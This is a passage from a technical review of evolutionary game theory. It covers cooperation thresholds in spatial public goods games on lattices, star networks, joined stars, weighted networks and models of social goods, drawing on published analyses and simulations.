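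In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2024) derived several of these limits for random regular graphs. Their equations track the share of players with each combination of strategy and number of cooperating neighbours, and treat the graph as if it had no loops. In the main version of their model, a player's score comes only from the group it hosts. With k = 4 and no noise, cooperators in this version survive above r = 2.5. As noise increases, the boundary approaches 5. Simulations with 100,000 players agreed with both limits, but the equations were less accurate at low noise around r = 4.

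For the usual game, in which players add up their payoffs from all their groups, the equations predict that without noise the outcome can change only at r = 25/n, where n is a whole number. This is because a player's choice then depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, and the counts that determine the payoffs are whole numbers. All the values in the table above have this form. For cooperators to survive, r must also exceed (k + 1)/(k − 1), or 1.67 for k = 4. This condition is far from sufficient, since it describes a cooperator with the best possible surroundings facing a defector with the worst.

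Takiguchi and Nemoto also explain why the last defectors persist. Between r = 6.25 and 8.33, a lone defector on a random regular graph still earns more than its neighbours and converts one of them. The resulting pair earns less than the cooperators around it, so one of the two switches back. Without noise, these clusters wander across the graph, alternating between one and two players, and merge when they meet until only one is left. Takiguchi and Nemoto argue that the two strategies coexist in this range, which Szolnoki and colleagues had classed as full cooperation.

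### Weak selection on a lattice

Under weak selection, an exact threshold is available for lattices and other graphs on which every position looks the same. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, start from random walks. Let s_n be the chance of finding a cooperator at the end of an n-step random walk from a player. The player's average payoff is then

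f = (r/G²) × (s_0 + 2k·s_1 + k²·s_2) − s_0.

The three terms count the player itself, its neighbours (each of whom shares two of its groups) and the players two steps away. When selection is weak, random copying determines how cooperators are arranged. In a large population, the difference s_n − s_(n+1) is then proportional to the probability that an n-step random walk ends where it began. That probability is 1 for zero steps, 0 for one step and 1/k for two.

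Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with players one step away, so its expected lead is proportional to

(r/G²) × (1 + 0 + k) − 1 = r/G − 1.

The lead is positive only if r > G. In finite populations too, Wang and Szolnoki's threshold is exactly the one for random groups, so the lattice does not help cooperators under this rule and weak selection. Javarone and Battiston's thresholds approached the same limit as noise increased.

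Under death-birth updating, the competitors for a vacancy are two steps apart. The expected lead now includes the chance that a three-step walk returns to its start, which is positive only if the graph contains triangles. If q is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked to each other, Wang and Szolnoki's threshold for large populations can be written as

r* = G²/(G + 2 + (G − 2)q).

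In the simplest case, a graph without triangles, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its competitors, and that neighbour contributes to two of the cooperator's pots. This adds 2r/G to the r that the cooperator gets back from its own G contributions, for a total advantage of r + 2r/G against a cost of G. The threshold for r is therefore G²/(G + 2). In *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone*, Li, Wu and Wang (2013) derived the same rule for random regular graphs, using an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. Their simulations, with 400 players and a million runs per setting, agreed with it.

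The table gives r* for large populations under death-birth updating.

| Graph | G | r* | r*/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 5 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 9 | 5.79 | 0.64 |
| Square lattice, 12 neighbours | 13 | 8.45 | 0.65 |
| Square lattice, 24 neighbours | 25 | 16.03 | 0.64 |

Triangles account for much of the difference between the lattices. With eight neighbours, a player is also linked to the players diagonally next to it, and three in seven pairs of its neighbours are linked to each other. Without these triangles, r* for groups of nine would be 7.36 instead of 5.79.

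Triangles do not always help cooperation under stronger selection, however. In simulations with pairwise comparison at K = 0.1, Flores and colleagues found fewer cooperators on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, than on the square lattice with four neighbours. Both lattices have groups of five, and the formula gives the kagome lattice a lower r*, 3.13, than the square lattice.

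### Survival is not the same as being favoured

The death-birth threshold, r* = 3.57, is numerically close to the survival threshold of 3.74, but the two are defined differently. The survival threshold applies to a large population that starts half cooperative, usually under strong selection, whereas r* is based on a single cooperator's chance of taking over. The update rules also differ.

Weak selection favouring cooperation is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperators to survive. At r = 4 and K = 0.5, cooperators survive on the square lattice under pairwise comparison, although weak selection under the same rule opposes them below r = 5. With death-birth updating, weak selection favours cooperation at r = 4 in a population of 400, but a lone cooperator's strategy nearly always dies out.

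Wang and Szolnoki also tested their formulas by starting small populations with about half of the players cooperating, running them until one strategy took over, and checking whether the final share of cooperators averaged more than one half. On a lattice of 400 players, they averaged 10,000 runs per setting. This method tests which strategy weak selection favors without relying on the rare runs in which cooperation spreads from a single player to the whole population.

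### Larger groups on the same lattice

A player's group can also extend beyond its immediate neighbours. The straight-edge calculation shows what happens when it does. Suppose each group is a square block of w × w players, so that G = w². Two players facing each other across the edge share most of their groups. The cooperator also belongs to w groups made up entirely of cooperators, each of which yields r. The defector belongs to w groups made up entirely of defectors, which yield nothing. The cooperator pays G in total, so it leads when w·r > G, or

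r > √G.

For groups of 9, this means r > 3 and r/G > 0.33. For groups of 441, it means r > 21 and r/G > 0.048. As groups grow, cooperators at the edge need a smaller return on their own contributions (r/G), but the total value of each contribution (r) must be larger.

Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, simulated groups of 5 to 445 players on a square lattice, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and keeping K/G at 0.1. The critical r/G for cooperators to survive fell as groups grew and showed no sign of returning to the well-mixed value of 1. It fell most when players could copy only their four nearest neighbours, less when they could copy anyone in the group they hosted, and least when they could copy anyone in any of their groups. Large groups help cooperation most when players earn part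 of their payoff from people they do not compete with.

The multiplication factors remained very large, so contributions returned a great deal to the group even though they returned little to the contributor. With groups of 301 and players copying within their own group, cooperators still died out at r/G = 0.24, or r = 72. With groups of 445 and players copying from any group, they died out at r/G = 0.6, or r = 267.

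Cooperation also failed in an unusual way when groups were large. Cooperators starting from prepared clusters advanced quickly at first and nearly eliminated the defectors. The few remaining defectors then belonged to hundreds of groups full of cooperators, which gave them very high payoffs. Others began to copy them, and defectors retook the whole lattice. A researcher who stopped the simulation during the first phase could therefore mistake a temporary advance for success.

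Large groups are less favourable to cooperation under weak selection. In the death-birth table above, r*/G stays close to 0.64 as groups on the square lattice grow from 9 to 25. On graphs without triangles, it equals G/(G + 2), which rises towards 1 as G grows. The large fall in r/G that Szolnoki and Perc observed concerns survival under stronger selection, so weak selection would not necessarily favour a single cooperator at equally low returns.

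### Fewer groups and chosen partners

In the usual game, the number of groups a player joins always equals the size of those groups. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, let the two numbers differ by using networks made of groups rather than links, where each player belongs to h groups of G players. Their method tracks how many cooperators typically share a group with a cooperator or a defector. It is approximate, but exact methods for nonlinear games on such networks become infeasible once groups have four or more members.

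For the standard game under death-birth updating and weak selection, their result is

r* = G × h/(h + 1).

The reasoning is similar to that for a graph without triangles. A cooperator gets back r/G from each of its h contributions, one per group. It also has on average one more cooperating co-player than its competitors, which adds another r/G. It therefore does better than they do if (h + 1)r/G exceeds its cost of h. This means r must exceed two-thirds of G when each player belongs to two groups, and five-sixths of G when each belongs to five. The threshold is lower with fewer groups because the extra cooperator then contributes a larger share of a player's income. Two million simulation runs per setting supported the approximation for groups of two and three.

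Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, keep an ordinary regular graph but let each player form groups with only some of its neighbours. A player with k neighbours plays in all the groups of n that it can form with them. Its score does not include groups that others form. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, the threshold is

r* = kn/(k + n − 1).

With eight neighbours and groups of five, this gives a threshold of 3.33, compared with 7.36 for the usual game on a graph with eight neighbours and no triangles. Much of this gap comes from the smaller groups, since the thresholds divided by group size are 0.67 and 0.82. The scoring rule also lowers the threshold by leaving out the groups that others host. If players invite all their neighbours, the groups are as large as in the usual game, but r* is G/2 instead of G²/(G + 2).

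Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction groups*, simulated players whose groups differed in size and let some of them repeatedly choose a new group. Changing groups made it easier for cooperation to emerge, but made it harder when a large share of players kept switching.

### How far below G the threshold can go

For the usual game on a large connected graph where every position looks the same, the death-birth formula implies that the threshold r* stays above G/2. The threshold falls as more of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. If all of them were linked, q would be 1 and r* would equal G/2, but each group would then be cut off from the rest of the population. Pires and Broom's isolated communities do reach G/2 under their two local rules.

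Since r* exceeds G/2, it is above 2 whenever players have three or more neighbours. The ring, where each player has two neighbours, therefore has the lowest threshold of these graphs, at r = 1.8. If players on a ring play in separate pairs, the threshold falls to 1.33, but a contributor still gets back 67% of each unit contributed. With pairwise comparison, the threshold is never below G under weak selection.

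With stronger selection, cooperation can survive when r is a smaller fraction of G, as the simulations with hundreds of players per group show, but only at values of r far above those on a ring. None of these regular graphs combines a private return near zero with an r close to 1.

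## Stars, hubs and other unequal networks

On a regular graph, every player shares in the same number of pots. In most social networks, a few players, the hubs, have many neighbours, while the rest have few. Hubs can lower the r that cooperation needs almost to 1, but they can also raise it. Their effect depends largely on whether players add up or average their payoffs.

### Cooperating and defecting hubs

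Santos, Santos and colleagues (2009) summarise simulations that three of them had published in *Nature* in 2008 and that drew attention to hubs. Earlier models had treated all players as equivalent, but these simulations used scale-free networks, where players differ in how many games they join, how large those games are and how much they contribute to each. Cooperation benefited most when every cooperator contributed the same total amount, however many games it joined.

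Perc and colleagues' normalised factor of 0.3, or r = 1.5 with four neighbours on average, also comes from unequal networks.

In a star network, one hub is linked to every leaf, and the leaves have no other links. Suppose there are 99 leaves, r = 3, cooperators put one unit into the pot of each game they play, and each player's payoffs are added up across games. If the hub cooperates and every leaf defects, the hub earns 48.5 and each leaf earns 1.5. The hub earns far more because it shares 99 of its 100 pots with only one other player, and each of those pots returns 1.5 to the hub for the unit it puts in. If leaves copy the hub and start contributing, the hub's income rises further, reaching 200 when all of them cooperate.

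At first, a defecting hub earns even more than a lone cooperating one. With 99 cooperating leaves, it earns about 151 and each leaf earns 2.5. But leaves that copy the hub stop contributing, and its income falls to zero once they all stop. On a scale-free network, where hubs are often linked to each other, a defecting hub whose leaves have stopped contributing can then lose to a cooperating hub.

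The cost rule matters as soon as a few leaves cooperate. A hub that cooperates along with j of the 99 leaves earns more than a defecting leaf when r exceeds 200/(98 + j) under a fixed cost per game, or 1/(0.49 + j/4) under a fixed cost per individual.

| Cooperating leaves | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per individual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r > 2.04 | r > 2.04 |
| 1 | r > 2.02 | r > 1.35 |
| 2 | r > 2.00 | r > 1.01 |
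| 10 | r > 1.85 | r > 0.33 |

Under a fixed cost per individual, the hub splits one unit among 100 pots, while a cooperating leaf splits one unit between two. The leaf therefore puts fifty times as much as the hub into each pot they share. A single cooperating leaf gives the hub an extra r/4, which is large compared with the hub's total cost of 1. Under a fixed cost per game, the hub pays 100, and one more cooperating leaf adds only r/2 to its lead. With ten cooperating leaves, the hub is ahead under the per-individual rule even at values of r below 1, where contributions cost more than they produce.

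### A threshold for any network

These comparisons each concern a single arrangement of strategies, so none of them gives r*. Wang and Su derived r* for any network under weak selection. They started by asking how alike two players' strategies would be if payoffs had no effect on copying.

Each player's strategy has a history: the player copied it from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, this history is a random walk on the network. If the walks from two players meet, both players inherited their strategy from the same source. The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of moves before walkers starting at i and j meet, if each move takes one of the two, chosen at random, to a random neighbour. It is zero when i and j are the same player, and otherwise

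τ_ij = 1 + ½ × (mean of τ_lj over i's neighbours l) + ½ × (mean of τ_il over j's neighbours l).

Two players with a short coalescence time are likely to have the same strategy. In a network of 100 players, finding the coalescence times means solving 4,950 equations together, one for each pair, which a computer can do quickly.

The game enters through the payoffs. Let a_il be the amount, per unit of r, that player i's average payoff rises when player l cooperates. The quantity

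Υ_ij = Σ a_il (τ_jl − τ_il),

summed over all players l, is large when the players whose contributions reach i tend to share i's strategy and not j's. The critical multiplication factor is then

r* = Σ w_ij τ_ij / Σ w_ij Υ_ij,

where both sums run over all pairs of players. The numerator reflects the cost of cooperating, which matters only when two competitors have different strategies. The denominator reflects how much more a cooperator receives than its competitors.

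The weight w_ij represents how often i and j compete. It equals i's number of neighbours times the probability that a random walk from i ends at j. The walk takes one step for pairwise comparison and two for death-birth updating. If players add up their payoffs, each weight is also multiplied by k_i + 1, so players in many games count for more. On a complete graph the denominator is zero, so no value of r is high enough.

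The calculation uses the arrangement of strategies that random copying would produce, so it leaves out any clusters that selection would build or destroy. It also shows only whether selection favors cooperators, not how much it changes a cooperator's chances.

Those chances can vary greatly with the starting position, but r* averages over all positions. Without selection, a player's chance of passing its strategy to everybody is proportional to its number of neighbours. On a star with nine leaves, a lone cooperator therefore has a 50% chance of taking over if it starts at the hub, but only a 5.6% chance if it starts at a leaf. The average over all ten positions is the usual 1/N, or 10%.

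### The star

Wang and Su derive the threshold for a star under death-birth updating with a short argument that needs no coalescence times. If a leaf dies, the hub's strategy fills its place whatever the hub earned, because the hub is the leaf's only neighbour. If the hub dies, the leaves compete only with each other for its place. The hub's payoff therefore never matters.

Each leaf plays in two games, its own and the hub's. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pot, including the share that comes from a competitor's contribution. In its own game, a cooperating leaf gets back r/2 from its contribution, while the hub's contribution, if any, is worth the same to every leaf. A cooperating leaf pays 2 in total. It therefore earns more than a defecting leaf only if

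r/2 > 2,

which gives r* = 4 for any number of leaves. The cooperating leaf's lead is the same whatever the others do, so the threshold also holds under strong selection. Adding up payoffs instead of averaging them doubles every leaf's score and leaves r* at 4.

A leaf gains from its own contributions at a lower r, once r exceeds the harmonic mean of its two group sizes:

r > 2/(1/2 + 1/(n + 1)).

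On a star with nine leaves, a leaf gains by cooperating when the multiplication factor r is above 3.33. At r = 3.6, for example, a cooperating leaf pays 2 and gets back 2.16, so it would lose by defecting. But 0.36 of this comes from the hub's pot, which also pays 0.36 to every other leaf. Compared with its competitors, the leaf gains only the 1.8 from its own pot, which is less than the 2 it pays, so selection works against it.

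As the star grows, r/G in the hub's game tends to zero. At r = 4 it is 0.4 with nine leaves, 0.04 with 99 and 0.004 with 999. Yet each leaf's own game returns 2 to the leaf for every unit it contributes there, enough to cover its contributions to both games, and the hub also gains from contributing. At its threshold, the star therefore favours only contributions that already benefit the players who make them.

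Wang and Su contrast the star's constant threshold of 4 with the 5.79 of a square lattice with groups of nine. This comparison is too favorable to the star, because the star's groups average fewer than three members. A ring, where every group has three members, has a threshold of 1.80 under death-birth updating. Even the square lattice with groups of five has a lower threshold than the star, at 3.57.

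Pairwise comparison also gives a critical r of 4 for a large star with average payoffs, although the hub's payoff now matters. When the hub and a leaf have different strategies, the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by about r/4 − 1, whether the cooperator is the hub or the leaf. The critical r is higher for small stars, for example 4.64 with nine leaves.

With accumulated payoffs, however, the threshold under pairwise comparison falls to 1.5 as the number of leaves grows. The hub then plays so many games that its payoff decides nearly every comparison. Per game, cooperating changes the hub's payoff by r/2 − 1, and a leaf's cooperation adds r/2 to what the hub earns in that leaf's game. In a large star, τ is 3 for the hub and a leaf, and 4 for two leaves. The hub's own cooperation therefore counts with weight 3, and its leaves' cooperation with weight 4 − 3 = 1, because leaves resemble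 the hub more than they resemble each other. Selection favours cooperation if

3(r/2 − 1) + r/2 > 0,

or r > 1.5. At that point the hub gets back about 75% of what it contributes and a leaf about 38%, so both would earn more by defecting.

### Joined stars

Linking the hubs of several stars lowers the threshold further. Wang and Su studied m stars of n leaves each, with every hub linked to every other. The table gives r* when n is very large.

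| Network | Payoffs | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | Average | 4 | 4 |
| One star | Accumulated | 1.5 | 4 |
| Two joined stars | Average | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Two joined stars | Accumulated | 1.4 | 1 |
| Three joined stars | Average | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Three joined stars | Accumulated | 1.38 | 1 |
| Very many joined stars | Average | 2 | 1.33 |
| Very many joined stars | Accumulated | 1.33 | 1 |

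The general formulas for average payoffs are r* = 4m/(2m − 1) under pairwise comparison and r* = (12m − 4)/(9m − 7) under death-birth updating. Both combine two kinds of competition.

Competition within a star gives a cooperator a lead of r/4 − 1, as on a single star, so it favours cooperation only above r = 4. Strategies rarely pass from one large star to another, so the members of each star usually all adopt the same strategy long before the whole network does. Everyone earns about r − 1 in a star of cooperators and about zero in a star of defectors, so competition between stars favours cooperation whenever r > 1.

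Under pairwise comparison, the two combine into the condition

(2m + 1)(r/4 − 1) + (m − 1)(r − 1) > 0,

and under death-birth updating into

(m + 1)(r/4 − 1) + 2(m − 1)(r − 1) > 0.

For three stars, these conditions reduce to 3.75r > 9 and 5r > 8, or r > 2.4 and r > 1.6. The few links between hubs have a large influence because they connect players who often differ. Walkers in different stars take about 2n moves to meet, while walkers starting at a hub and one of its own leaves take only about 2m + 1.

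With accumulated payoffs and death-birth updating, the outcome depends almost entirely on competition between stars. When a hub dies, its leaves compete with the hubs of the other stars to fill its place. Those hubs add up payoffs from n or more games and the leaves from only two, so the result depends on whether a cooperating hub earns more than a defecting one. The threshold therefore approaches 1 as the number of leaves grows. Wang and Su's exact formula for two stars gives 1.50 with ten leaves per star, 1.07 with 100 and 1.007 with 1,000.

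When r is barely above 1, a hub gets back about half of each unit it contributes and a leaf about a quarter. The leaf gets back half of what it puts into its own pot but almost nothing of what it puts into the hub's. Joined stars therefore combine an r close to 1 with a low private return, which none of the regular graphs did.

Under a fixed cost per game, r* cannot be below 1 on any network. Joined stars come as close to this limit as possible with accumulated payoffs and death-birth updating. For average payoffs, the lowest threshold among these examples is 4/3, with very many hubs. The theorem gives the threshold for one network at a time, so it does not rule out other networks with thresholds between 1 and 4/3.

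The effect of linking hubs depends on the update rule. Wang and Su also considered birth-death updating, in which players reproduce in proportion to their fitness and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under this rule, the threshold for large stars is 4 with average payoffs and 2 with accumulated payoffs, whether or not their hubs are linked.

A threshold of 1 is also a poor guide to how often cooperation wins. Two joined stars with 1,000 leaves each have 2,002 players, so the benchmark for a lone cooperator is a 0.05% chance of taking over. Without selection, the chance is about 25% if the cooperator starts at a hub and 0.025% if it starts at a leaf, and nearly all players are leaves. Selection must be extremely weak for the formula to apply. At r = 2, the hub of a fully cooperating star of this size earns about 1,000, so even δ = 0.01 would multiply its fitness by more than 20,000.

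### All small networks

Wang and Su surveyed all 12,111 networks with three to eight players and found that r* was at most 30 for 98.6% of them under pairwise comparison and 99.1% under death-birth updating. They describe an r* in this range as a relaxed condition.

A limit of r = 30 is very high for such small populations. No group has more than eight members, so at that limit players get back at least 3.75 for every unit they contribute. The survey therefore shows that cooperation can spread on almost any network if r is high enough, but not that it spreads when returns are low.

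Most eight-player networks need at least as high an r as the star does. Under pairwise comparison, the star's threshold is 4.85, which is among the lowest 0.97% of the 11,117 networks of this size, so about 99% of them need an r of at least 4.85. Under death-birth updating, its threshold is 4, which is among the lowest 7.11%, so about 93% need an r of at least 4.

The best networks all have few links. They are more like a line under birth-death updating and more like a star under death-birth updating. The two worst are the complete graph and a network that closely resembles it.

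The survey also included the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give a single neighbour a larger benefit and gets nothing back. In this game, no network supported cooperation under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating, and 51.5% failed to support it under death-birth updating. Wang and Su attribute the better results of the public-goods game to self-reciprocity on networks that separate the groups. This explanation fits the single star under death-birth updating, where the outcome depends only on the return from a leaf's own pot. On joined stars, differences between whole stars also matter, and they can favour players who lose by contributing.

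### Degree, triangles and inequality

To separate the effects of different features, Wang and Su calculated r* for random networks of 100 players, averaging over 1,000 networks for each setting. They used average payoffs.

Adding links at random raised the threshold, just as having more neighbours does on regular graphs.

Triangles lowered the threshold r*, but substantially only under death-birth updating. The test started with a ring on which each player was linked to the two nearest players on either side. Rewiring some of the links at random destroyed triangles, and r* rose. Before rewiring, half of all pairs of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, and the formula for regular graphs gives a threshold of 2.94 in a large population. The formula gives 3.57 if there are no triangles.

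In a variant of the star called a "ceiling fan", this effect depends strongly on the update rule. The hub's neighbours are linked in pairs, and each pair forms a triangle with the hub. With many pairs and average payoffs, r* is 3.38 under death-birth updating but 5.25 under pairwise comparison. An outer player gains from its own contribution only when r exceeds about 4.5. Selection under death-birth updating therefore favours contributions that hurt the outer players who make them when r is between 3.38 and about 4.5, while selection under pairwise comparison opposes contributions that help them when r is between about 4.5 and 5.25.

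Unequal numbers of neighbours had a smaller and less regular effect. In this test, 98 players joined a network one after another, each linking to two earlier players and favouring those who already had many neighbours. Strengthening this preference lowered r* slightly at first and then raised it. Wang and Su also simulated the game on three sample networks with about four neighbours per player. Cooperation did best on the rewired ring, less well on the random network and worst on the scale-free one.

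This ranking seems to contradict the simulations from 2008, in which scale-free networks helped cooperators. The scoring rule accounts for at least part of the difference, because the 2008 simulations added up each player's payoffs, and being in many games is an advantage only when payoffs are added up. For the cooperating hub with 99 defecting leaves at r = 3, the hub's accumulated payoff is 47 higher than a leaf's. At δ = 0.01, a leaf that compares itself with the hub therefore copies it with probability 0.62. When payoffs are averaged, the hub scores 0.49 and the leaf 0.77, so the leaf copies the hub with probability slightly below one half.

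The 2008 simulations also started with many cooperators, used stronger selection and recorded the long-run number of cooperators, whereas r* concerns a lone cooperator under weak selection. Neither result shows that unequal networks help or hinder cooperation in general.

Wang and Su found high thresholds in real networks. They calculated r* for an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, a class of 29 Australian pupils, a food web of 69 groups of species in the Everglades and a network of physical contact among 17 barn swallows. Across all update and scoring rules, r* was between 1.37 and 2.33 times the average number of neighbours. Accumulated payoffs lowered it slightly in most cases. For the tribes, who have 7.25 neighbours on average, r* was between 13.3 and 16.9. The average group has 8.25 members, so a contributor to a group of that size would have to get back at least 1.6 times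 what they put in. Wang and Su conclude that these networks are worse for cooperation than regular graphs with the same average number of neighbours, and that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations.

### Unequal interaction

In all these networks, every link counts equally, although people interact more with some neighbours than with others. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave each link a weight for how often the two players interact. The weight affects how much a cooperator puts into a neighbour's pot, how much the cooperator receives from that pot and how likely the neighbours are to copy each other. They used death-birth updating, weak selection and payoffs averaged using these weights.

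Their formula for r* is an approximation because it ignores correlations between neighbours' strategies. They tested it with a million simulation runs per setting on networks of 100 players. It was accurate when weights varied moderately, but it was off by about 10% on random regular and small-world networks when a few links were far stronger than the rest.

Wang and colleagues inferred from the formula that links between poorly connected players should be strong and links between hubs weak. They therefore set each weight in proportion to 1/(d_i × d_j), where d_i and d_j are the numbers of neighbours of the two players. On scale-free networks with a fixed average number of neighbours, this lowered the threshold r*. More unequal networks also now had lower thresholds than less unequal ones, the reverse of the pattern with equal weights.

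They then applied the formula to nearly 30,000 random networks and counted those with an r* below the average group size, a far stricter test than Wang and Su's limit of 30. The share of networks that passed rose from 42% with equal weights to 76% with the new weights. The new weights also lowered the threshold on all 13 real networks tested, including friendship, email and collaboration networks.

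How often players interact can therefore change whether hubs help or hinder cooperation when payoffs are averages. The reason is harder to explain because the weights change both the game and the pattern of copying. Wang and colleagues point to links between poorly connected players, where mutual cooperation forms most easily in their simulations. The new weights give these links more influence.

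The results for stars depend much less on this choice. On a single star, every link joins the hub to a leaf, so all links receive the same weight and r* remains 4. On joined stars, the new weights make the links between hubs much weaker than those to the leaves, so strategies spread between stars less often. Differences in strategy between stars also last longer, and when the stars have many leaves, the two effects cancel. For three large stars, the death-birth threshold with average payoffs is still 1.6.

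Weights cannot lower the threshold below 1 in this model either, because the argument for that limit also holds for weighted averages.

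## When selection favours contributions that cost more than they return

When contributors pay a fixed cost per game, r* cannot fall below 1. It can fall below 1 if a hub pays a single fixed cost however many neighbours it has. The hub may then receive far more than it pays, even when the contributions as a whole cost more than they return. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak showed in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* that selection can favour contributors in this situation.

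### Three kinds of social good

Their model has no common pot. Each player either produces a good for its neighbours or produces nothing, and a producer gets no share of its own good. The benefit b and the cost c can each be fixed or proportional to the producer's number of neighbours, k. In each good's two-letter label, the first letter describes the benefit and the second the cost, with p for proportional and f for fixed. The last three columns give payoffs when everyone produces.

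| Good | Producer pays | Each neighbour receives | Square lattice, every player | Star with three leaves, hub | Star with three leaves, each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pp | kc | b | 4(b − c) | 3(b − c) | b − c |
| ff | c | b/k | b − c | 3b − c | b/3 − c |
| pf | c | b | 4b − c | 3b − c | b − c |

A blood donor who gives a fixed volume, divided among those who need it, produces an ff-good. A donor who tries to give each recipient as much as possible, at a growing cost, produces a pp-good. Maintaining a park produces a pf-good, since one visitor's enjoyment need not reduce another's. McAvoy and his co-authors consider the fourth combination, a fixed benefit with a proportional cost, less natural.

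The distinction between pp-, ff- and pf-goods hardly matters on the lattice, because any result for one good carries over to the others after rescaling b or c. Payoffs from a pp-good are four times those from an ff-good, and a pf-good is an ff-good with a benefit four times as large. No rescaling works on the star. A leaf has only one neighbour, so under the ff rule it gives its entire benefit to the hub, while the hub divides its own benefit among all the leaves.

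The goods also differ in how large b/c must be for total benefits to exceed total costs when everyone produces. For pp- and ff-goods, b/c must exceed 1 on any network. For a pf-good, it only has to exceed the number of players divided by the sum of their neighbour counts. On a star with 99 leaves, this threshold is 100/198, or about 0.51.

### When selection favours producers

McAvoy and colleagues derive a condition that covers nearly any update rule under weak selection. For pairwise comparison, it has a simple form. Let s_i be 1 if player i produces and 0 if it does not, and let f_i be its payoff. Selection favours producers if

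Σ E[(s_i − s_j)(f_i − f_j)] > 0,

where the sum runs over all linked pairs and E is an average over the mixed populations that random copying creates. A pair with the same strategy adds nothing. If the strategies differ, the product is the producer's payoff lead over the non-producer.

Payoffs are proportional to b and c, so the condition reduces to γb > βc, where γ and β depend on the network, the update rule and the kind of good. If γ is positive, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is β/γ. If γ is negative, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour contributing, and selection can instead favour spite, in which a player lowers its own payoff to harm others. The costs do not affect γ, and the pp and pf rules distribute benefits in the same way, so a network that supports one of these goods at some ratio also supports the other at some ratio.

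The paper's test is whether a lone producer is more likely to take over than a lone non-producer. In this game, under weak selection, this is equivalent to the producer's fixation probability being above 1/N, because one strategy's fixation probability rises above 1/N by as much as the other's falls below it.

For a pp-good, the critical ratio cannot lie between 0 and 1 under pairwise comparison or death-birth updating. If b < c, a producer's cost for each neighbour exceeds the benefit that neighbour could return, so the producer always earns less than a non-producer. The same is true of cooperators under a fixed cost per game when r < 1. This argument does not hold for ff- and pf-goods.

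### A star with a critical ratio below 1

When an ff-good is played on a star with n leaves under pairwise comparison, each comparison is between the hub's payoff and a leaf's, because every link joins the hub to a leaf. If the hub and one leaf have different strategies in a large star, then under random copying each of the other leaves has the hub's strategy with probability 2/3 and the differing leaf's with probability 1/3. These probabilities follow from the coalescence times, which are 3 for the hub and a leaf and 4 for two leaves.

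If the hub is the producer, about two-thirds of the leaves produce too, and the hub is ahead of the non-producing leaf by roughly 2nb/3 − c. If the leaf is the producer, only about a third of the leaves produce. The hub still collects nb/3 from them, so the producer is now behind by nb/3 + c. The two cases are equally likely, and the producer's average lead is

nb/6 − c.

The critical ratio is therefore about 6/n, which approaches zero as the star grows. For a star of any size with at least four leaves, it is

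(b/c)* = 2n(3n − 1)/((n + 1)(n² − 4n + 1)).

The critical ratio first falls below 1 with ten leaves, where it is 0.86. With 99 leaves, it is 0.062, so selection favours producers even when the benefit they create is only about a sixteenth of what they contribute. The pf-good has almost the same critical ratio, 0.064, but the pp-good's is 3.21.

For example, with c = 1, b = 0.5 and 99 leaves that all produce, the hub earns 48.5 and each leaf loses 0.995. A leaf that stops producing saves its cost and ends up just above zero, but it can compare itself only with the hub, which still earns 48. When it does, at δ = 0.01, it copies the hub and resumes production with probability 0.62. Leaves have no links to each other, so none of them can copy a leaf that has gained by stopping.

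The hub would earn slightly more, 49.5, if it stopped producing, but the leaves would then tend to copy it and its income would shrink. The hub's wealth therefore favours production only while the hub produces.

Production is also difficult to start. A hub that produces alone earns −1, less than any leaf, and it earns more than the non-producing leaves only when at least three others produce. These first producers have to come from random copying. Selection raises the chance that production spreads only slightly. At δ = 0.001, a lone producer placed at random takes over with a probability of 1.01%, compared with 1% without selection. With rare mutations, the whole population produces about 50.5% of the time.

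### Several hubs and other update rules

The paper's example is a "rich club", in which m central players are linked to one another and to each of n peripheral players, who have no other links. A star is a rich club with m = 1. As the periphery grows, the critical ratio under pairwise comparison approaches 4m − 1 for pp-goods and zero for ff- and pf-goods. More central players make the ff-good harder to sustain, since each peripheral player divides its benefit among them. For a large periphery, the critical ratio for ff-goods is roughly 2m(4m − 1)/n, so with six central players it falls below 1 only when there are several hundred peripheral players.

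Death-birth updating gives very different results for the same network. With m = 6 central players and a large periphery, the critical ratio for the ff-good is 4m(2m − 1)/(m − 1), or 52.8, while the pp- and pf-goods have negative ratios. When a central player dies, most of the competitors for its place are peripheral players. They all receive the same amount from the centre, so producers do worse than non-producers by the cost of producing. On a single star, peripheral players are the only competitors for the centre, and selection does not favour an ff-good at any ratio.

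Critical ratios below 1 are still possible under death-birth updating. If the hubs of two large stars are linked and one hub dies, its leaves compete with the other hub to fill the vacancy, and that hub's payoff depends on whether its own leaves produce. The critical ratio for the ff-good is then about 5/n, where n is the number of leaves on each star. McAvoy and colleagues also report ratios below 1 for ff- and pf-goods on dense clusters of stars and on some random networks. The result is therefore not limited to one unusual graph, but both the network and the update rule must give hubs with high payoffs enough influence.

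Having many neighbours is not enough by itself for selection to favour contributions that cost more than they return. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) analysed weighted networks in which every player's links have the same total weight. A player with many neighbours interacts less with each of them, and its payoff is a weighted average over these interactions. Under death-birth updating in a large population, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the network's "effective degree", a weighted harmonic mean of the players' effective numbers of neighbours. A player's effective number of neighbours is 1 divided by the sum of its squared link weights.

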